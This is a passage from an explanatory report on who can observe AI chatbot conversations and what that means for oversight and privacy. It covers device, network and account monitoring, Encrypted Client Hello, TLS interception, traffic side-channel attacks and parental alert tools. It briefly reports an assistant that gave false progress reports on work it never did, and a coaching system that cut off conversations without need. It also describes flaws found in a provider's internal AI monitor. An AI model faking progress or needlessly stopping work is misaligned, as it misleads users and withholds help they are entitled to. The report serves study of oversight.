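# Third-party monitoring of AI conversations as a form of oversight, and its privacy costs

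## Who can watch an AI conversation, and what would count as oversight

Third-party monitoring of AI conversations means that someone other than the user or the company that runs the AI model observes what the user and the model write to each other. The usual monitors are parents, employers, schools and network operators, who may worry that a child is in danger or that an employee will paste a client list into a chatbot. Their access also interests people who work on AI safety, because it lets someone the model's maker did not choose see how the model answers real users. Can this access serve as a check on how models behave once the public is using them, and what privacy do users lose when someone else reads their conversations?

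The provider is the company that runs the model or chatbot, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A third-party monitor is anyone other than the user or the provider who observes a conversation. A transcript is the full text of a conversation, with the user's messages and the model's replies. Independent oversight means that someone the provider does not control checks a model's behaviour and has a way to get faults corrected. Much third-party monitoring does not meet this definition, and most of that was never intended as oversight.

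### From the keyboard to the model and back

Device monitoring reads a conversation before the device encrypts it or after the device decrypts it. If a sixteen-year-old asks ChatGPT a question on a school laptop, software that can read the keyboard, screen or browser page can copy her message as she types or the reply when it appears. Whoever manages the device decides what to install, so the monitor is usually a school, a parent or an employer's IT department. Some products, such as keystroke loggers, capture only what she types. A browser extension that reads the page captures both her messages and the replies, along with the model name if the page displays it.

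Before the message leaves, the laptop encrypts it with TLS, the standard encryption between a device and an online service. The school's network and the internet company cannot read the message, but they can usually tell which site the laptop contacted, when, and how much data went each way. To read the message, a network must decrypt the traffic in transit, which works only if someone has set the laptop to trust that network.

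The provider's servers decrypt the message and add text that the user never sees. This text, called a system prompt, sets the model's tone, limits and tools. The model writes a reply to the combined text, and automatic filters may screen both. The reply then travels back the same way. Only the provider has the complete record: both sides' words, the system prompt and the exact version of the model. Its staff can sometimes read conversations. OpenAI has told business customers, in a statement that the Mozilla Foundation quotes, that authorised employees open conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a chat with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it.

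The last place to watch a conversation is the account, where the provider stores a copy. An employer or school that administers the account can get that copy, and the transcripts and related data the provider gives it make up the account record. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says that an administrator may be able to access and export users' prompts, their uploaded files and the model's outputs. This does not apply to a personal account unless an organisation has claimed it. Anthropic's format for Claude labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant and includes any tools the model called and the text they returned, but it has no field for hidden instructions. The monitoring vendor Enkrypt AI lists custom agents' instructions among the contents of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, but organisations set up those agents for themselves, and their instructions are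 separate from the text OpenAI adds to every chat.

| Place | Who may be there | Site name | User's words | Model's words | Model version | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Parent, school, employer | Yes | Yes | If the software reads the page | Only what the screen shows | No |
| Network | School, employer, internet company | Usually | Only by decrypting | Only by decrypting | Rarely | No |
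| Account | Employer or school administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often a model name | Custom agents' only |
| Provider | Provider's staff and software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring is more complicated when one company builds a product, such as a homework tutor, on another company's model. The tutor's maker writes its own hidden instructions, and both companies handle the text. The account route does not cover these products. Anthropic's compliance service does not provide conversation text to customers who build on its developer platform, and Enkrypt AI gives a similar warning about applications built on OpenAI's. If the tutor's maker wants a record, it has to keep one itself, and a school that bought the tutor would have to ask the maker for it.

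### Three things a monitor may look for

Suppose a hospital employee pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot, mentions not having slept for a week, and asks about a drug dose, and the model gives the wrong one. A monitor for danger to the user would flag the lack of sleep, while a monitor for leaks of confidential data would flag the patient's name. To detect the model's error, a monitor would have to check the dose in the reply against the correct one, which it can't do with a list of keywords.

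Most existing tools do the first two jobs. The alerts that chatbots send to parents look for signs that a child is at risk. Workplace tools come largely from computer security, and their makers describe them as security tools. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, suggests using its feed of ChatGPT Enterprise messages to see which users are most active, which models and tools are in use, and what activity looks unusual. It does not suggest checking whether the answers were any good. An employer could do that with the same feed, which includes the replies, but would have to build the check itself.

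Monitoring conversations for danger is only a limited check on the model. An alert about a user in despair can fire whether the model answered well or badly, and a cheerful user who gets terrible advice may not trigger one. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations from a service that offers AI coaching between therapy sessions, which kept monitoring for danger separate from evaluating the model. One program watched every conversation for danger as it happened. Separately, a language model scored each conversation on qualities such as empathy and clinical appropriateness, and psychologists and social workers read a subset. The reviewers found that the safety thresholds treated some expressions of distress as more serious than they were, and that the system cut conversations off when the situation didn't warrant it. Finding these problems required people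 to read what had happened to the users, because a count of alerts would have made the system look useful.

### Why look from outside when providers already look

Providers search their own traffic for faults and are getting good at it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to check whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. The models read only conversations from users whose settings allow it. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave progress reports on work that did not exist while the user waited for hours. In another, it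 wrote spreadsheet code that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to delete only some cells. Users seem not to have noticed some of the faults at all.

This is good evidence that transcripts contain information about how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that having the provider read them is enough. OpenAI chose what to look for and which examples to print, and nobody outside the company can rerun the search. Sheahan reports the twofold ratio but not how often each fault occurred.

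Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two general reasons why developers' checks on their own models fall short. Developers have trouble anticipating all the risks of what they build, and they have a conflict of interest because the people judging whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to release it. A developer's monitoring system can also have flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI internally and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

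Brundage and colleagues think outsiders who can test only public products often lack the access to assess risk, and they want auditors to have deep, secure access to confidential information. By that standard, a parent or an employer with a stack of transcripts has little access. But a parent reading on the device can do so without the provider's permission, which an auditor usually needs. This independence from the provider is the main argument for treating third-party monitoring as oversight.

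### Five tests of oversight

**Independence from the provider.** The monitor should not answer to the company whose model it is checking. Providers accept this in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it. It also matters who controls the findings, and even the outside assessors Anthropic has given access work under limits. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Parents are clearly independent of the provider. Employers mostly are too, although an employer who relies on the account record depends on the provider for the evidence. Independence from the provider does not put a monitor on the user's side, however. An employee may especially not want their employer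 to read the chat, even if the employer has every reason to be honest about the model.

**Access to the model's replies.** A monitor who sees only the user's messages, or only an alert, has to guess what the model did. Sometimes a monitor needs the user's next message as well as the model's reply. In the spreadsheet case, the mistake came to light only when the user ran the code and wrote back to complain.

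**Monitors need enough conversations to find rare faults.** The base rate is how common a fault is among all the conversations examined. Recall is the share of real faults that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real faults. When the base rate is very low, a detector with high recall usually has poor precision, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across an enormous number of harmless conversations.

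Some faults are very rare. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity outside such tests. Public chats are a different population with different faults, so these numbers do not apply to them. They do suggest that one family, or even one large employer, could read chats for years without meeting the kind of fault that worries safety researchers most. Common faults are easier to find. Sheahan mentions a conversation in which the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same needless question. If a model does that habitually, a few hundred chats might be enough to reveal it.

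The low base rate also affects how to read published results about detectors. Sheahan reports that newer models are better judges of misbehaviour because their recall has improved. However, misbehaviour was more common in the test set than it is in real traffic. On real traffic, the same judge would have lower precision, raising more false alarms for each case of misbehaviour it found.

A monitor could read a large volume of conversations and still miss harms that develop slowly. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), on AI in healthcare, points to harms that build up over weeks or months, such as a user's growing dependence on the model or a distorted belief that the model keeps repeating back to them. Because no single reply would look wrong, a monitor would need one person's conversations over a long period, which is close to the most intrusive record anyone could keep.

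**Tying a fault to a particular model and version.** A report that a chatbot said something awful is of little use to an engineer unless it identifies the model and version. Providers frequently change their models, the hidden instructions and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI knows which model wrote each reply, so Sheahan could report that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but took a less colloquial tone. Outsiders have less information. Anthropic gives administrators the name of the model selected for each chat, though the entry may be empty for older chats. Elastic's description of its ChatGPT feed mentions the model, but its list of fields for individual messages doesn't include it. Even a correct model name doesn't show the hidden instructions, which may have caused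 the fault.

Oversight requires **a route to correction**, meaning that somebody can act on what the monitor finds. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires in one article that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically, and in another that people can effectively oversee them during use. Keeping the log does not satisfy the second duty. The coaching service's reviewers had a route to correction because they worked within its quality process and could recalibrate the thresholds. Outsiders can have one too, and Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but those testers had an arrangement with the developers. A parent who reads a bad reply can take the phone away or write to the provider, and an employer can threaten to cancel the contract,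 but neither can change the model or find out whether the provider did.

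## What network operators can read as encryption spreads

Monitoring an AI conversation from the network requires less cooperation than monitoring it anywhere else. A school that runs its own wifi can record all the traffic that crosses it without installing software on students' phones or getting help from the AI provider. But encryption already hides the words of the conversation, so schools and internet companies can't see from the traffic how the model behaves. A standard published in March 2026 can hide the name of the chatbot as well.

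### What TLS hides and what it leaves visible

Suppose a student opens a chatbot in a laptop's browser. Several things happen before the first message leaves.

1. The laptop looks up the site. It sends the site's name to a directory service, the Domain Name System (DNS), and gets back a numerical address. Traditional DNS sends the name as plain text, while newer versions encrypt it.
2. The laptop connects to the numerical address. The network has to see this address to deliver the data, but many sites may share one address.
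3. The laptop sends a greeting, called the ClientHello, to start the TLS connection. The greeting carries the site's name in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A server that hosts several sites needs the name to know which one the visitor wants, and the two sides have not yet agreed on a key to encrypt it with.
4. The two sides agree on keys, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate and everything after it.

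From then on the network operator can't read the student's messages, the model's replies or the address of the particular page. The operator can still see how much data goes each way, and when.

School filters and company firewalls mostly identify a site from the greeting that opens a connection. They used to read the site's certificate, which older versions of TLS sent unencrypted. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how their makers switched to the SNI field, the part of the greeting that contains the site's name, when TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate. The name is enough to block a chatbot or count how many students use it. How much it reveals about a person depends on the site. Half the school may use a general chatbot, but the name of a chatbot for people with an eating disorder reveals something private to the network operator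 before the student types anything.

### How the site name disappears

In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) call the site name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3". Their document, RFC 9849, is the standard for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a TLS extension that hides the site name. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published the document after about eight years of development and testing.

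The greeting comes first, so the laptop needs a key before it has contacted the server. ECH gets the key from DNS, where the site publishes a public key in the same kind of record that browsers already use to set up newer kinds of connection (Ullrich, 2026, *Encrypted Client Hello*). The browser then writes two greetings. The inner one names the real site, and the browser encrypts it with the public key. The outer one carries the encrypted greeting and, in place of the site's name, a harmless name that belongs to the hosting company. For sites behind Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of other sites, the outer name is cloudflare-ech.com. Cloudflare decrypts the inner greeting and connects the laptop to the right site. If the browser's key is out of date, the server can send a new one, and the browser tries again before it sends the user's data.

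When a laptop uses Encrypted Client Hello to reach a site hosted by Cloudflare, the network operator can see from the outer name that it has connected to something at Cloudflare. An outer name shared by a million sites hides a great deal about which one was visited, but one used by a single site hides very little. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found both cases, including hosts that used the site's own name as the outer name. The DNS lookup must also be encrypted, because otherwise it reveals the site's name before the connection begins.

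Hajda and colleagues also have the best figures on deployment, though these are more than a year old. In February 2025, 1.1 million of the 13.4 million web domains they scanned (8.2%) offered ECH, and Cloudflare ran 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, about one in five people using Firefox made at least one ECH connection a day, but the share of connections was far smaller. Firefox made about 180 million real ECH connections a day and more than 60 billion in which it sent only random filler in the same place, which browsers do so that real ECH does not stand out. A network operator could therefore still read the site name in the great majority of connections in 2025.

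Support has widened since. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, reports that OpenSSL, the encryption software on most of the world's servers, added ECH in version 4.0, though that release will take years to reach them all. Vercel, another hosting company, has begun to switch ECH on for some customers' domains. Google describes Android 17 as the first major mobile operating system with broad support. According to Android Developers' *Adopting Encrypted Client Hello (ECH)*, Android uses ECH by default when an app's networking library supports it, but only in apps built for Android 17 or later, so it will arrive app by app. Apple's systems can use ECH, but a developer who tested an iPhone found no system-wide setting to turn it on, according to the developer's posted request, *Enable Encrypted Client Hello (ECH, RFC 9849) by default on iOS/iPadOS*.

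A network operator can sometimes identify a site even when it offers ECH. Loading a web page takes dozens of connections, and each has to use both ECH and encrypted DNS to keep the site's name hidden. Hajda and colleagues loaded the pages of about 150,000 domains that offered ECH. The first connection kept the name hidden 97% of the time. But in 9% of cases, another request to the same domain exposed the name, often because the owner had not protected an address beginning with "www", "cdn" or "api". A chatbot's page that fetches its replies from an unprotected "api" address would expose the site's name in the same way.

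### The objection from schools and filter makers

Campling and colleagues argue the operators' case in an Internet-Draft, a working paper that is not a standard. One of its five authors works at the UK Safer Internet Centre, and two work at Broadcom, which sells network security products. They don't dispute that ECH has good uses, but they object that browsers and apps may turn it on without telling the device's owner. They also argue that many organisations have a duty to see what ECH hides.

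In some places, schools must filter the web to receive funding. Filters that read the SNI field, which contains the name of the site being visited, work on any phone that joins the wifi, with no set-up on the phone. Finance firms may have to keep complete records of their communications to guard against insider trading. Some countries require or encourage internet companies to offer parental controls, many of which depend on site names. An operator who can no longer read names might block numerical addresses instead, which would also block every harmless site that shares one of those addresses.

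Operators lose little of this visibility on their own equipment. A school can turn ECH off in the browsers it manages. It can also strip the ECH key from DNS answers, so the browser goes back to naming the site in plain text. Ullrich suggests blocking the relevant DNS records, and Ristić points out that a network can drop any connection whose outer name is cloudflare-ech.com. Campling and colleagues list several such measures themselves. The main losses are on personal phones that use encrypted DNS and in apps that have no setting to turn ECH off.

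Governments can use the same techniques, which is the main privacy argument for encryption. Niere, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention*, note that Russia has begun to block ECH connections to Cloudflare. Hajda and colleagues write that China and Iran seem to target encrypted DNS. A school filter, a café owner who snoops on the wifi and a national censor all read the same field in the connection's greeting, and the protocol can't show it to one and hide it from the others. Hiding it from all of them seems the right default for the standard, because a school has other ways to protect its pupils, some of them on devices it owns, while a dissident whose government runs the network often has no other protection.

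The dispute matters very little for oversight of AI models. A site name shows that a student visited a chatbot at 10.40 on Tuesday, but not whether the chatbot answered sensibly. A school that can no longer see site names therefore loses a way to control students, but hardly any information about the model.

### Decrypting traffic on managed devices

To read the conversation itself, a network operator has to break into the TLS connection, a practice known as TLS interception. An administrator first installs a root certificate on each laptop, which tells the browser to accept any site identity that the school has signed. When the student opens the chatbot, a machine on the school's network called a proxy answers in its place with a school-signed certificate for the chatbot's address, which the laptop accepts. The proxy then makes its own connection to the real chatbot and passes messages between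 the two, decrypting and re-encrypting each one, which gives it both sides of the conversation in plain text.

This is the only case in which a network operator gets good evidence about a model. The school sees the question and the answer without depending on the provider for either, but it still doesn't see the hidden instructions.

Intercepting traffic this way creates considerable security risks. The proxy sees passwords, medical appointments and bank balances as well as chatbot conversations, so anyone who breaks into it gets all of them. The laptop can no longer check the real site's identity, because it connects only to the proxy. If the proxy doesn't check properly, every laptop behind it may connect to an impostor while the browser shows the usual padlock. Anyone who steals the school's signing key can also impersonate any site to every laptop that trusts the key. In 2015, researchers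 found a similar problem on Lenovo laptops shipped with an advertising program called Superfish. The program intercepted TLS with the same signing key on every machine, and once someone had extracted the key from one laptop, it worked against all the others.

Careful operators reduce the harm by not decrypting traffic to some sites, such as banks and clinics. The proxy has to identify the site before it decides whether to decrypt, and it usually does so from the SNI field. Campling and colleagues therefore warn that ECH could backfire, because proxies that can't read the site's name may decrypt everything. This is a fair worry about apps where an administrator can't disable ECH. It matters less elsewhere, since an operator with enough control to install a root certificate can usually switch off ECH as well.

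Interception fails on devices the operator doesn't control. A student's own phone doesn't trust the school's signature by default, so the browser shows a warning or refuses to connect. Many apps are stricter than browsers. Since 2016, Android apps have by default ignored root certificates that a user adds, and some apps accept only the provider's own certificate. The student can also switch from wifi to mobile data, which bypasses the school's network.

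Campling and colleagues mention one way around this: requiring people to install the operator's certificate on their own devices before they can join the network. A school that did this could see students' chatbot use again, but it could also decrypt much of their other browser traffic on that network.

### Chatbots that the provider cannot read either

Some newer services try to keep even the provider's staff and software from reading a conversation. They run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read.

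Before sending a message, the user's device must check that the environment is really sealed. It requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the software running inside, and compares this with the version the company has published. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only a key held inside the sealed environment can decrypt it. The model reads the message and writes its reply there, and the reply is encrypted before it leaves. The company's engineers can see that the machine is busy but can't read the conversation.

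Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the co-founder of the messaging app Signal, runs entirely on this principle. Meta's Private Processing applies it to AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Ristić says that Meta's system relies on sealed environments in AMD processors and Nvidia's AI chips, and that the security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and had described the audit by April 2026. Apple took a similar approach in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. These large companies have mostly used the design for features inside other products. ChatGPT works differently. The search for hidden faults that Sheahan describes was possible only because OpenAI could read its users' past conversations.

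The protection has limits. Users have to trust the company that made the processor, and someone with physical access to the server could tamper with it. The published software may also contain mistakes that leak data, so an outside audit is worth having.

These services block third-party monitoring more completely than ordinary encryption does. A school's proxy can decrypt the TLS connection, but the conversation inside has a second layer of encryption that the root certificate can't unlock. If the service stores no readable transcript, it has no account record to give an employer. The provider can't search conversations for signs of harm unless it builds the search into the sealed software, and methods of reporting on conversations without revealing them are still experimental. The design that best protects the user's privacy therefore also keeps out the provider, which is best equipped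 to notice a misbehaving model. Anyone who wants to read such a conversation must do so on the user's own device.

### What the size and timing of a reply give away

Encryption hides what a message says but does little to hide its length. This matters for chatbots because a language model produces its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and most chatbots send the tokens to the screen as they come. Someone watching the encrypted traffic sees a long series of small packets whose sizes and timing follow the text. Engineers call these outward features a side channel because they leak information without revealing the content directly.

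An early attack by Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and identify the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare responded in 2024 by adding random padding to each token in its AI products.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked the narrower question of whether an observer could pick out people who raise one particular subject. They chose the legality of money laundering, had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, on topics such as rainbows and coding courses. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to tell money laundering from everything else. They then tested the classifiers on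 20 versions of the question that had not been used in training.

Most people who use a chatbot aren't asking about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the detector's projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5 to 20%, meaning it would miss most of the target conversations but every alarm would be correct. For eight of those, precision stayed at 100% even at 50% recall. Traffic from other models revealed very little. For two from Amazon, only about one alarm in a thousand would have been correct.

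If an internet company carries 1,000,000 conversations and 100 are about the legality of money laundering, a detector with a recall of 5 to 20% finds between 5 and 20 of them. Whether those 5 to 20 people stand out depends on the number of false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. In a test of that size, one false alarm is enough to lower the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%, exactly the figure that McDonald and Bar Or give for four of the models. The test therefore can't distinguish a perfect detector from a very good one. A detector that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would still get through a single run without an error about one time in ten.

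| Unrelated conversations wrongly flagged | Target conversations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 to 20 | About 100 | 5% to 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 to 20 | About 1,000 | 0.5% to 2% |

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, but they also give reasons to think a real attacker could do better. Their classifiers improved with more training data, and they tested only single questions, while a long conversation or several from the same person would give an observer more data. Even the result in the bottom row of the table is bad for privacy, because a government that has narrowed a million conversations to a thousand can investigate those by other means, and most of the people it investigates will have asked about something else.

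The same detector is nearly useless as a check on the model. It can show that someone asked about the law on money laundering, but not whether that person was a bank's compliance officer, a student or a criminal, or whether the answer was right. An observer might be able to guess that the model refused, because refusals tend to be short, but right and wrong answers of the same length look much alike in encrypted traffic.

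McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the problem in June 2025, and all their results predate the fixes that followed. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some others declined to act or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding the tokens with random text, sending tokens in batches, and mixing in fake packets, but none of these defences fully stopped the attack. On models that were especially hard to protect, each took only 3.5 to 4.8 points off the attack's combined score for precision and recall, out of 100, and the fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Still, they judged that padding probably makes the risk too low to matter in practice for now.

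### Reconstructing whole conversations

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text itself from services that already had defences. They examined seven common ways of building an AI product and found that only the large providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were well protected. Products that other companies build on those providers' models were less protected. The provider may pad or batch the reply on its way to the company that made the product, but that company's web page then sends the text to the user token by token, without padding or batching. A stranger on the same network may therefore be able to infer what pupils are asking a homework tutor built on another company's model.

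Zhang and colleagues recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation with medical and legal products built on models such as DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-4o, counting both prompts and replies. The figure measures similarity to the original, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the words were right. The test conversations were also easier to guess than most. The medical prompts followed a common format, and the closest examples in the researchers' collection already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning without the rest of the method. The full method raised that to about 0.96 in three of six experiments and slightly lowered it in the other three. Legal clauses vary more, and the full method raised the score for those prompts from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. An observer also needs access to the same product and a good idea of what people use it for.

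A monitor almost certainly could not use such a reconstruction to catch a model's mistakes, because another language model writes the recovered text, choosing plausible words that fit the observed lengths. If a chatbot tells a patient to take 8 milligrams when the right dose is 5, the traffic can look the same as if it had said 5, and the reconstruction may well contain the more sensible number. It could therefore hide the error from an overseer, even though the patient has lost most of the privacy of the conversation.

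Unlike McDonald and Bar Or, Zhang and colleagues list no fixes by vendors, but they simulated stronger defences. Fake packets barely helped until they made up a large share of the traffic. Padding hid the lengths but left the timing of the tokens, and how much that reveals depends on the model. Using timing alone, a classifier choosing among ten topics identified the topic of a medical conversation 11% of the time for GPT-4o, about as often as guessing would, and more than 70% of the time for DeepSeek.

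### Recognising the model from its traffic

Side channels may have one use for oversight, which is helping to identify the model that wrote a reply. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent each of 60 prompts to 10 models 100 times and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. A classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time. It could also distinguish two models that had the same base and differed only in later training.

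The kind of request also leaked, but less reliably. The classifier sorted prompts into six categories, such as writing code or summarising a text, with a headline accuracy of 76.7%. Its accuracy was 67.4% on prompts it had never seen, using only the reply, compared with about 17% for guessing.

In principle, somebody could monitor a chatbot's traffic to detect when its provider quietly changes the model, without reading anyone's conversation. This would be much harder in practice. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, and their classifier only had to choose among models it already knew. Rewording the prompts cut its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. They also stress that the fingerprint belongs to the whole system that serves the model, so new hardware or a change in how the provider sends text might look the same as a new model. An observer who detected a change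 would still have to question the chatbot to find out whether the change mattered, which anyone with an account can do without invading anyone's privacy.

*Detecting Shadow AI*, which is about finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, lists further drawbacks of traffic analysis for employers. The method needs a recording point on the network and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. Its results are only probable and don't identify the program or person responsible. It also comes close to revealing content that a tool for enforcing company policy should not examine.

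### What still works

Device monitoring still works when traffic is encrypted, because the text has to be readable on the screen. ECH, padding and running the chatbot in a sealed processor do not prevent it, provided that the monitor controls the device and the software captures the replies. Account records also remain available, but only where the provider keeps a readable copy and the user's account belongs to an organisation. TLS interception works only while the operator manages the device and the service adds no second layer of encryption, so it is effectively device monitoring in which the text is read elsewhere.

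When a sixteen-year-old talks to a chatbot on her own phone, over mobile data and through a personal account, no network operator can read the conversation. The mobile company can see that she is online and perhaps which service she uses. Her parents can read the conversation if they can get into the phone, or they can rely on the provider to warn them when something seems wrong.

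## Tests of the alerts that chatbots send to parents

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI give parents some information about how their children use AI, but none shares the conversations themselves. In 2026, testers from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, posed as teenagers in crisis to find out when ChatGPT alerts a parent. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, and the testers learned far more about ChatGPT from its replies.

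### What the companies tell parents

ChatGPT's alerts work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. One sends an invitation and the other accepts it. Either can end the link later, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three reasons for an alert: a serious concern about self-harm, behaviour that may point to disordered eating, and the loss of the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

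According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software first looks for signs of danger related to self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. In a July 2026 update to that post, OpenAI added the alerts about violence, which it does not intend to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger. It announced the eating-disorder alerts a month later in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

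An alert gives the type of concern and advice on where to find help. It includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI tells parents that its support staff can't provide the transcript either.

As well as alerts, Meta gives parents a list of topics from the last seven days. The list has at most ten broad headings, such as School, Travel or Relationships, and the teenager can see it too. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear as Relationships. Health and Well-being covers both a sprained ankle and recovery from drug use. Parents see neither the question nor the reply. They also can't tell whether the chatbot gave a proper reply, because Meta lists the topic even when the chatbot declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations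 Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

Meta's alerts cover suicide and self-harm, and began in July 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. A dedicated AI system flags conversations, and a person reviews every flagged one before an alert goes out. When the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta still alerts the parent, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the alert leaves out the teenager's exact message.

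Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, has told parents the least. Its weekly email, introduced in March 2025, gave the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they used most and the time spent with each, but nothing from the chats, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The company's Safety Center text, which ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool* quotes from a May 2026 version, still lists the top characters as part of the report. A later help-centre page, which the age-verification company k-ID reproduces, lists only screen time. In both versions the teenager has to invite the parent. The reports now matter less because Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters on 25 November 2025, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes.

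### Products that read the child's device

Some parents instead buy monitoring software for the child's own phone or tablet, such as the American products Bark and Aura.

Bark has scanned conversations with Snapchat's chatbot since 2023 and with ChatGPT since 2025, in both cases on Android devices and on a phone that Bark sells. It advertises the service partly as a check on the chatbot. Bark (2025) opens its announcement by asking parents whether they are worried about what ChatGPT may be telling their child, and Bark (2023) warns that Snapchat's chatbot may answer questions about sex or drugs. But the alerts Bark describes are for dangerous subjects, such as suicidal thoughts, and Bark doesn't offer to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct. In *Parental controls reimagined*, Bark says that it alerts parents to worrying situations without giving them full access. An alert does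 contain a short excerpt, according to a CyberInsider review, so a parent may see some of the actual text.

Aura offers alerts about self-harm and high-risk AI apps, along with a summary of the tone and themes of a child's messages. Its software includes an optional keyboard that records what the child types. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues used records from that keyboard to study 3,363 young Americans in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, and they state that the method can't observe the chatbot's replies. If a child types something violent into a role-play app, Aura's record is the same whether the app refused or joined in.

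Six of the nine people who wrote that study work for Aura, so its figures come partly from a vendor, although a medical journal published them. The researchers counted "user-app-days", meaning everything one child typed into one app on one day, and classed 62% of them as use of AI as a tool and 15% as involving violence. In its publicity, Aura (2026) reported these figures as 62% of children and 15% of conversations. One child contributed 364 user-app-days, while the typical child contributed four, so a few heavy users could account for much of either percentage. The families in the sample had also all installed monitoring software, and may have had a particular reason to.

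| Product | What reaches the parent | Child's words | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Type of concern, or notice of a ban for violence | No | No |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics a week, and alerts about suicide or self-harm | No | No |
| Character.AI | Time spent, and in some versions the top characters | No | No |
| Bark | Alerts with a short excerpt | In part | If the excerpt includes them |
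| Aura | Apps used, tone and themes, and alerts about self-harm | In summary | No |

### Posing as teenagers in crisis

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections and study tools that ChatGPT turns on for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published that day, Torney and Radesky asked on behalf of Common Sense Media how long the alerts take to reach parents and how often they fail to arrive. They worried that unreliable alerts would leave parents feeling safer than they should.

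OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media on the original parental controls, and its 2025 launch post quoted Torney calling them a good starting point. By mid-October 2026, when TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reported the results, the organisation was asking OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether.

Common Sense Media's assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, draws on more than 4,000 prompts. The testers sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, before the launch, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They examined the alerts in two ways.

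The first was an experiment to find out what it takes to set off an alert. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent's account before the first message, and left the settings alone. They divided the accounts equally among four invented teenagers:

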